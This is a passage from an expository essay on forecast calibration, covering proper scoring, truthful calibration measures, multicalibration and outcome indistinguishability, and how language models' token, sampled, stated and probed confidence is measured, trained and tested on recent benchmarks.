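For the robot this is 0.001, the distance from its two credences back to 0.5. The distance is hard to compute, partly because it depends on the cases themselves, while most evaluations record only credences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues prove that, roughly speaking, it may be impossible to tell a distance of 0.01 from one of 0.1, its square root, using such records alone. Several practical measures estimate the distance as well as this limit allows. Błasiok and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the result.

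### When honesty looks like miscalibration

Measures of calibration often give a forecaster a reason to misreport its credences, but the Brier score does not. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events that come in blocks of three. The first is a fair coin toss, the second is certain not to happen, and the third is certain to happen. An honest forecaster forecasts 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 blocks, the coin will probably not land heads exactly 150 times, so the honest forecaster will look slightly miscalibrated.

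A dishonest forecaster can avoid this. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster gives the second event a probability of 0.5, knowing that the event won't happen. If the coin lands tails, the forecaster gives the second event a probability of 0 and the third 0.5, knowing that the third will happen. Either way, each block contains two forecasts of 0.5, and exactly one of the two events happens. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, but its average Brier penalty is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's 0.083.

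An even simpler trick is to replace every forecast with the average of them all. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this never worsens a forecaster's score, and often improves it, on all the earlier calibration measures they consider. A doctor judged by these measures would have a reason to tell every patient they had the same risk of cancer.

Hartline and colleagues then construct a measure on which honesty is always the best policy, which they call the averaged two-bin calibration error. For *T* forecasts, it works as follows:

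1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each bin, add up the forecasts, subtract the number of events that happened, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by *T*².
4. Average the result over all possible boundaries.

If the true probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*_T and the outcomes are independent, luck adds Σ *p*ₜ(1 − *p*ₜ)/*T*² to the expected score. This amount doesn't depend on where the boundary falls or what the forecaster says. The rest of the expected score can't be negative and is zero for an honest forecaster, so nobody can expect to do better by lying.

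The proof assumes that the forecaster makes all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, show that when forecasts and outcomes alternate, no measure can be perfectly truthful while also tending to zero for calibrated forecasters and staying above zero for miscalibrated ones. This is because an honest forecaster can have bad luck and then improve its record by lying. Suppose it honestly says 0.5 for ten coin tosses and all ten land tails. If it then faces ten events that it knows will happen, it can make its record look perfect by saying 0.5 for those too. But such runs are rare, and Gokul and colleagues also construct measures on which the advantage of lying becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

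### Becoming calibrated without knowing anything

Suppose the warehouse robot's cameras have failed. Every morning it has to give a probability that the crate will be on shelf 3, and every evening it learns whether the crate was there. An opponent who wants the forecasts to be wrong decides where the crate goes. If the robot follows a fixed rule that the opponent knows, the opponent can put the crate on shelf 3 whenever the robot gives a probability below 0.5 and somewhere else whenever it gives 0.5 or more. Every group of forecasts will then be off by at least 0.5.

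Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that the robot can win if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. This works even if the opponent knows the robot's method and all its past forecasts, as long as it can't see the result of today's random choice. The robot becomes calibrated in the long run wherever the crate goes, even though it knows nothing about how the opponent moves it. Hart reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that journals repeatedly rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the first version.

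Hart's own proof is short:

1. Suppose the robot knew the opponent's method, including the odds of any dice the opponent rolls. It could work out the probability that the crate will be on shelf 3 each day and report that number, rounded to one of a short list of values. Over enough days, the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
2. With a fixed number of days and a finite list of forecasts, each side has finitely many strategies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then applies. If the robot has a good reply to every method the opponent could use, including random ones, it also has a single random method that is good against all of them.
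3. The robot can therefore use that method without knowing what the opponent is doing.

Hart shows that *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*, so 1,000 days are enough to bring it down to 0.1.

This proof shows that a method exists without constructing one. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how to build such methods by choosing each forecast to offset past errors. It begins with the easier goal of making the average forecast match the average outcome. The robot can do this by forecasting 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's outcome, which is 1 if the crate was on shelf 3 and 0 if it wasn't. The sum of its forecasts then stays within one of the number of days the crate was on shelf 3. If the crate is there every other day, starting with the first, every forecast is wrong but their average is still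 almost exactly right. Calibration is harder because the frequencies have to match for each forecast value separately, but a more careful way of offsetting past errors achieves it.

A calibrated record is therefore poor evidence that a system has information about the thing it is forecasting. The robot with dead cameras must learn the outcomes to be calibrated, but it needs no information about where the crate is before it makes each forecast. Miscalibration is more informative. If only 40 percent of a system's 0.7 claims turn out to be true over a long period, people would be wrong to treat its 0.7 as a 70 percent chance, even if it sorts the claims well.

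Stricter tests have the same problem. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem that Alvaro Sandroni published in 2003. The theorem applies to any test that is decided after a fixed number of forecasts and that someone who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can pass it with the same high probability, whatever the outcomes.

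One way around this theorem is to limit the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a test around sequences of outcomes that spell out a large number followed by its factors. To pass it without knowing how the outcomes arise, a forecaster would have to factor such numbers, and no fast way to do that on an ordinary computer is publicly known. Another way is to compare two forecasters. If only one of them knows the true probabilities, some tests can identify which one.

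Foster and Hart conclude that we should test expertise with the Brier score. A forecaster can guarantee itself a calibration error near zero, but it can't guarantee a low Brier penalty. If the opponent places the crate by tossing a fair coin, every method has an expected average penalty of at least 0.25. If the crate's movements follow a pattern, a forecaster that detects the pattern can do better. But a penalty of 0.21 might be poor or the best anyone could achieve, depending on how predictable those claims were. So Foster and Vohra regard proper scores as a good way to compare two forecasters, but not to certify one on its own.

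### The reference class problem

All these tests apply to groups of claims, but people often want to know about a single case. Like the crate on a low shelf at night, that case may belong to several classes with different frequencies. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) give the example of Alice, whose life insurer wants to know the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could count deaths among women of her age, people with her blood pressure or people in her job, and each count might give a different answer. If the insurer uses everything it knows about Alice, she may be the only member of the class.

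Calibration groups together all the cases that received the same forecast, but this doesn't solve the problem of choosing a class, because the grouping depends on the forecaster. In the example of the 100 claims, the first forecaster may give a claim 0.7 and the second may give the same claim 0.4, and both numbers match the frequencies in their groups.

More data on outcomes wouldn't reveal a true probability for a single case either. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before time began, so the probability of rain on any day is 0 or 1. The weather records of the two worlds would look alike.

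### Calibration in many groups at once

We can require a forecaster to be calibrated in many reference classes instead of choosing one. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement, called multicalibration, in 2018. Suppose the robot gives a credence of 0.7 to each of its readings of 200 blurred labels. It is right about 90 of the 100 labels on low shelves and 50 of the 100 on high shelves. It is calibrated overall, since 140 of its 200 readings are right, but not for either kind of shelf. Changing the credences to 0.9 for low shelves and 0.5 for high ones corrects this and lowers the average Brier penalty from 0.21 to 0.17.

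In general, if a forecaster's credences are too low by *d* on average in a group that makes up a share *s* of all cases, raising each of them by *d* lowers the Brier penalty by *sd*². The same holds for lowering credences that are too high. An engineer can therefore search a list of groups for one where the credences are off on average, correct them, and search again. Correcting one group may introduce errors in an overlapping group, but each correction reduces the total penalty. Because the penalty can't fall below zero, the engineer will eventually run out of large errors to correct.

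Under multicalibration, the robot's credence about a crate on a low shelf at night has to fit the records for both low shelves and nights, so nobody has to decide which class is the right one. Someone still has to list the groups, and each group has to be large enough for its frequency to be informative. Two multicalibrated forecasters can also disagree about particular cases, as long as their differences cancel out within every group.

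### Forecasts that no test can refute

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) generalizes calibration from groups to tests. Imagine a medical board checking a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached, which are either what really happened or simulated from the program's predictions. If the program gives a patient a 0.7 probability of survival, for example, the simulated patient survives with probability 0.7. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if the board can't tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones.

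More exactly, let *y* be the real outcome for patient *x*, let *y*′ be the simulated one, and let *A* be a test that outputs 1 or 0. The predictor *p* is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test *A* in the class,

|Pr[*A*(*x*, *y*; *p*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*x*, *y*′; *p*) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number chosen in advance. Gopalan and Hu point out that ordinary calibration fits the same pattern. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody could tell real outcomes from simulated ones by looking only at its forecasts and the outcomes.

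Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access. At the first, the board sees only the patients and their outcomes. At the second, it also sees the program's prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it can ask for predictions about other patients, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code. Outcome indistinguishability at the second level is essentially the same as multicalibration, with each class of tests corresponding to a collection of groups. Predictors that pass at the third and fourth levels also exist, but under plausible assumptions about computation, they may have to be far more complex than the tests they pass.

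In this sense, a credence of 0.7 that a patient will survive can be right even though the patient will either survive or die. It is right if it belongs to a set of predictions that no test in the class can refute, so whether it is right depends on the tests. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no available test can tell which are which. Then no available test can refute a prediction of 0.5 for everyone. If someone invents a scan that distinguishes the two groups, the same predictions fail, although nothing about the patients has changed.

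### Making two forecasters agree

If the data leave room for different predictions about the same person, it may seem arbitrary to deny someone parole on the basis of one model when an equally good one would recommend release. Roth and colleagues argue that two parties who share the same data can't be stuck in this position, because any large disagreement can be used to improve at least one of the models. Their procedure has four steps:

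1. Find the cases in which the two models' probabilities differ by more than some amount ε.
2. Divide these cases into those where the first model's probability is higher and those where the second's is higher, and take the larger group.
3. Compare each model's average prediction for this group with the frequency in the data. The two averages differ by more than ε, so at least one of them must be off by more than ε/2.
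4. Correct that model's predictions for the group, then start again.

If the models disagree by more than ε on a share α of all cases, the group in step 2 contains at least α/2 of all cases. By the *sd*² rule, each correction then lowers one model's Brier penalty by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. The penalties can't fall below zero, so the process has to end, and it ends only when the models nearly agree on nearly every case.

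The two forecasters of the 100 claims can settle their disagreement by comparing their forecasts with the outcomes in each of the second forecaster's two groups. The first forecaster says 0.7 for every claim. The second says 0.9 for 60 claims, and 90 percent of those are true, so the first has to change to 0.9 for them. The second says 0.4 for the other 40, and 40 percent of those are true, so the first has to change to 0.4. They now agree, and the first forecaster's penalty has fallen from 0.21 to 0.15. Both were perfectly calibrated at the start, so checking calibration alone would have given neither of them a reason to change.

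Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. Every correction makes a model more accurate, but corrections stop once the models agree. Two weather models that both put the chance of rain at 0.5 every day agree from the start, so neither is corrected, even if a third model could predict the rain perfectly. The argument also relies on shared data. If two robots learn only from the backwards shelf sensor, the procedure will make them agree on its false reports.

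The models may also still disagree about some individuals. Roth and colleagues imagine that two models end up within one percentage point of each other for 99 percent of people, but that a man called Kasey is in the remaining 1 percent. The procedure doesn't determine which prediction about him is right. Because few people are in his position, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction is more favorable to them.

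## How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Suppose a language model learns from text in which 60 percent of the sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and 40 percent with "Canberra". If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6, it predicts this text as well as possible. It may also be perfectly calibrated, in the sense that tokens it gives a probability of 0.6 come next 60 percent of the time. But 0.6 is too high a credence that Sydney is the capital, because the capital is Canberra. If most writers made the same kind of mistake on a hundred questions, the model could favor a wrong answer to every one of them with a confidence of 0.6.

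The model in this example is calibrated to text but not to fact. These two kinds of calibration are similar on subjects where most of what people write is accurate, so a model trained only on text can still be fairly well calibrated about the world. Its calibration also depends on what we count as its confidence.

### Four signals of confidence

Researchers use at least four signals:

| Signal | How researchers obtain it | What it matches if it is calibrated |
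|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gives the next token | How often that token comes next in text |
| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count the answers that mean the same thing | How often the most common answer is right |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | How often answers given with that number are right |
| Activations | Train a probe to predict whether the model will answer correctly | How often answers with that reading are right |

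The signals can differ even for one question. Suppose that after "The crate is on shelf", a model gives "3" a probability of 0.5, "three" 0.3 and "4" 0.2. The token probability of "3" is only 0.5, but about 80 percent of the model's answers would place the crate on shelf 3. If someone asked the model how sure it was, it might say 95 percent.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model can be well calibrated on one signal of confidence and badly on another. They add that users see only the text, so users depend on stated confidence and on behavior such as hedging. In a multiple-choice test, researchers can also compare the probability a model gives to an option's letter as the next token with how often that option is right. Much of the early work on language models used such tests.

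### What later training does to calibration

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that the neural networks then used to classify images were more accurate than older ones but overconfident. They removed most of the overconfidence by dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also had models judge their own answers, and used the probability the models assigned to the token "True" to measure their confidence.

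OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the pre-trained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in models trained on human ratings, but adjusting the temperature largely corrected it. In those models, the later training seems to have made the probabilities too extreme without destroying the information in them.

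In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pre-training should produce calibration. Suppose that on questions where a model gives its most common answer 70 percent of the time, that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model could then predict the correct answers better by making its most common answer slightly less probable on all such questions. Pre-training should make an adjustment this simple, provided the model can recognize those questions. To recognize them, the model must be able to predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up giving each answer, though it needn't be able to tell which answer is correct.

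This explanation predicts that pre-trained models will be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence. It does not predict calibration after further training, which no longer rewards matching text, or when a model reasons step by step, because the model may be unable to predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions, measuring confidence by agreement. Only the pre-trained models that gave short answers were reliably well calibrated. But the explanation applies only to the extent that answers in the training text match those in the answer key. It gives no reason to expect calibration on questions like the one about Australia, where most of the text is wrong.

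### Frontier models in 2026

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that models can't train on them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table.
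- Calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Questions about a particular word in a well-known book.
- Questions that hardly anyone could answer without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Each model answered every question three times, each time giving a probability that its answer was right. The researchers scored these probabilities with the Brier penalty. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always said 25 percent would get 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both at 0.103. GPT-5 got 0.117 with its standard amount of reasoning, 0.121 with more and 0.141 with less. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got 0.367.

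ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. For the top two models, this rests on a tie: Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most right answers, 82.7 percent, and its penalty was the same as Claude's to three decimal places. The Brier penalty also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Someone who was right 82.7 percent of the time and always stated that figure would get 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Gemini's confidence in particular answers therefore improved on a constant by 0.040.

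A human volunteer's results show more clearly that good confidence doesn't require high accuracy. The volunteer got only 70.5 percent right but had a penalty of 0.105, almost as good as the best models. Giving every answer the same 70.5 percent confidence would have produced a penalty of 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208, which is 0.103 worse. The volunteer's confidence was also much more useful than Gemini's for telling which answers to trust. The volunteer had a minute per question and could use the internet, which may have made it obvious which answers were guesses.

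Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the questions that were meant to be unanswerable, the strongest models tended to give 25 percent confidence but were right more often than that. Flash-Lite usually gave either about 25 percent or more than 80 percent, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

Developers of newer models rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical reports for recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but none on calibration.

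### Inner estimates and stated confidence

When a model states too much confidence, it may lack information about how likely it is to be right, or it may have the information and fail to use it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation. They studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights. They had each model answer each question 50 times, and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything. In Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares.

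They trained a second probe to predict the confidence a model stated when asked to rate its chances of solving a problem without actually solving it. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction. This is limited evidence of separation, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also give related readings if activations tend to vary along both at once.

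Miao and Ungar also compared the difference in average activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its chances of solving a problem, the two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, they pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine as low as −0.63.

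To make stated confidence match the first probe's estimate, the researchers changed the models' activations. They first measured how far the stated number moved when they pushed the activations along the confidence direction by different amounts. For each new question, they then chose the push that should produce the number the probe recommended. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error fell for all three models:

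| Model | Error before steering | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

The improvement shows that the models' activations contain useful information about their accuracy and that researchers can control what the models state. It doesn't show that a steered model uses its own estimate. The researchers trained the probe to extract that estimate using right and wrong answers, and they could have given users the probe's number directly. Because the probe reads the activations before the model answers, it detects which questions are hard for the model, not whether a particular answer is wrong.

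### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also train the model itself to state its confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward as Damani and colleagues, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

After training, the model's accuracy on factual questions had hardly changed, rising from 34.5 to 35.8 percent, but its expected calibration error had fallen from 0.383 to 0.049. Before training, it stated a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6 percent of its wrong answers, and afterward for only 3.9 percent. The trained model's Brier penalty was 0.166, compared with the 0.230 it would have received for stating its average accuracy every time, so it had learned to do more than that.

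The same reward worked less well in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. Its confidence also stayed too high on hard problems. From an easier benchmark to a harder one, its success rate dropped by 39.1 percent but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7 percent.

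Wang and colleagues attribute this to the confidence values the model stated before the training, when fewer than 5 percent of its responses gave a value below 0.5. Reinforcement learning rewards only the responses a model produces. If the model almost always states 0.95, it rarely produces the responses in which 0.4 would earn more reward on a hard problem, so the training has little chance to reinforce them. They prove that when a model states one value with probability 1 − ε, the total size of the learning signal for changing that choice is at most 2ε.

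Their remedy is to teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. They have it answer each question 50 times and give each response a target confidence. The target is halfway between the share of right answers and 1 if the response was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the share is 0.6, so right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses for each target. Across 16 benchmarks and five ways of rewarding confidence, this improved both calibration and the separation of right answers from wrong ones.

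All these methods calibrate a model to whatever checks its answers, including any mistakes in the answer key.

### Why matching text produces false statements

A model that matches its training text well will make some false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a version of this result, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it. The 2025 paper's argument compares making statements with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones.

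Let *V* be the set of true statements the model might make, *E* the set of plausible false ones, and |*V*| and |*E*| their sizes. We use the model as a classifier by counting it as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, and as rejecting it otherwise. Half the test statements come from the true text, and half are picked at random from *E*. The argument then has three steps:

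1. Suppose the model accepts a share *s* of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up at least *s* of what the model writes.
2. Suppose it rejects a share *r* of the true text. If it is calibrated, about the same share of its own writing consists of statements it rejects. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of its writing can be true statements of this kind, since there are |*V*| true statements and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest must be false.
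3. The false statements in the first two steps don't overlap, so we can add them. The classifier's error rate *m* is (*s* + *r*)/2, and therefore

error rate of the model's writing ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The model's miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the shares of the training text and of its own output to which it assigns a probability above the threshold. Pre-training should keep δ small, because otherwise the model could match the training text better just by scaling its probabilities up or down on one side of the threshold.

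Suppose a model has to name a stranger's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One statement is true and 364 are false. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Then *s* is 0, *r* is 1 and *m* is one half. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

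Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such cases are. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They use a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items that appear only once in a sample is used to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. A model can only guess a birthday it has never seen.

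One objection is that an AI system doesn't have to make such errors. A program could look up answers in a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues agree, and conclude that a model that makes no errors can't be calibrated to text in their sense. Kalai and Vempala likewise noted that developers' later training reduces false statements but makes models less calibrated. Someone who wants facts may still prefer such a model.

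The theorem also doesn't account for a model's stated confidence. A model that gives a date and adds that it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right still counts as making an error, even though that level of confidence is reasonable.

### Why a model might guess instead of saying "I don't know"

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but common tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit for "I don't know".

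They propose that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*)

points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and with 0.9 it loses 9.

The argument shows that the usual grading rewards guessing, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. Stating a better rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a later test in which Kalai and colleagues gave four frontier models an equivalent rule. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

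Moon tested four small open models, each at three stages of training. With a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share of questions they declined by less than one percentage point. The models responded to the suggestion that they could abstain, but hardly at all to the threshold.

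In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they scored 0.037, so their failure to follow it can't be due only to not knowing their own chances of being right. These models had only 3 billion to 8 billion weights, and developers hadn't trained them on the rule. Kalai and colleagues' proposal is meant to change what developers train for, and testing prompts alone can't show whether it would.

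### Confidences that break the laws of probability

Calibration compares confidence with the facts, but credences should also be consistent with one another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, test for this with a set of measures that Matta and colleagues also call CoherenceBench. Three of its requirements come from the laws of probability:

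- A model's confidences in all the possible answers to a question should add up to 1.
- Its confidence in the answer to a two-step question should equal its confidence in the first step multiplied by its confidence in the second step, given the first.
- It shouldn't be more confident about a two-step question than about the second step alone, once it has the answer to the first.

In the main tests, a Qwen model answered each question 16 times. When the researchers asked how confident it was in each answer, it nearly always gave a confidence close to 1, even when the answers were incompatible. Its confidences in the different answers to a question added up to about 6 on average, when they should have added up to 1.

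Confidences measured by agreement do add up to 1, because they are shares of the same set of answers, but they broke the third requirement on 31 percent of questions. Stated confidences broke it on only 4.9 percent, but this was because a model that is almost certain of everything has little room to be more confident about one question than another.

Matta and colleagues describe such confidence measures as appearing well calibrated, but the measures were not well calibrated on the researchers' own questions. The calibration error, computed from squared gaps, was 0.25 for agreement and 0.78 for stated confidence. A signal can be calibrated without being consistent, but these results don't show this. When the researchers had a Llama model reason step by step, its calibration error fell by 22 percent and its inconsistency also fell, with the average departure from the second requirement down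 41 percent.

The 31 percent probably also includes some ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model is asked where the architect of a certain town hall was born. The architect was Meyer, but the model believes it was Silva, whom it knows to be Portuguese, so it is 90 percent confident in "Portugal". When asked where Meyer was born, it is only 40 percent confident in its best answer. This breaks the third requirement, but being sure about Silva and unsure about Meyer is consistent with the laws of probability. The test would be fairer if it included only questions on which the model gets the first step right.

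Agreement may also be a poor measure of credence. A person who is 60 percent sure that a crate is on shelf 3 may answer "shelf 3" every time, because it is the best guess. Matta and colleagues accept that a violation can come either from inconsistent beliefs or from a measure that doesn't reflect the beliefs. They argue that in both cases the numbers are unsuitable for uses that need consistent probabilities. This is right, but only inconsistent beliefs would count against the model's having credences.

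The stated confidences that add up to 6 are stronger evidence of inconsistency, though they come from separate runs, each of which had just produced the answer it was rating. If beliefs belong to runs, as the differences between runs in Smolin and Wilder's study suggest, several runs may have disagreed without any of them contradicting itself. It would be more informative to ask a single run about each answer separately and then offer it bets on them. Asking it to divide 100 percent among the answers wouldn't settle the matter, since it could make the numbers add up just by following the instruction. If the run claimed to be 95 percent sure of each of six incompatible answers but bet as though only one could be right, its stated numbers would be poor reports of its credences. If it instead accepted bets that together guaranteed a loss, there would be much less reason to say that it had credences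 about the question at all.
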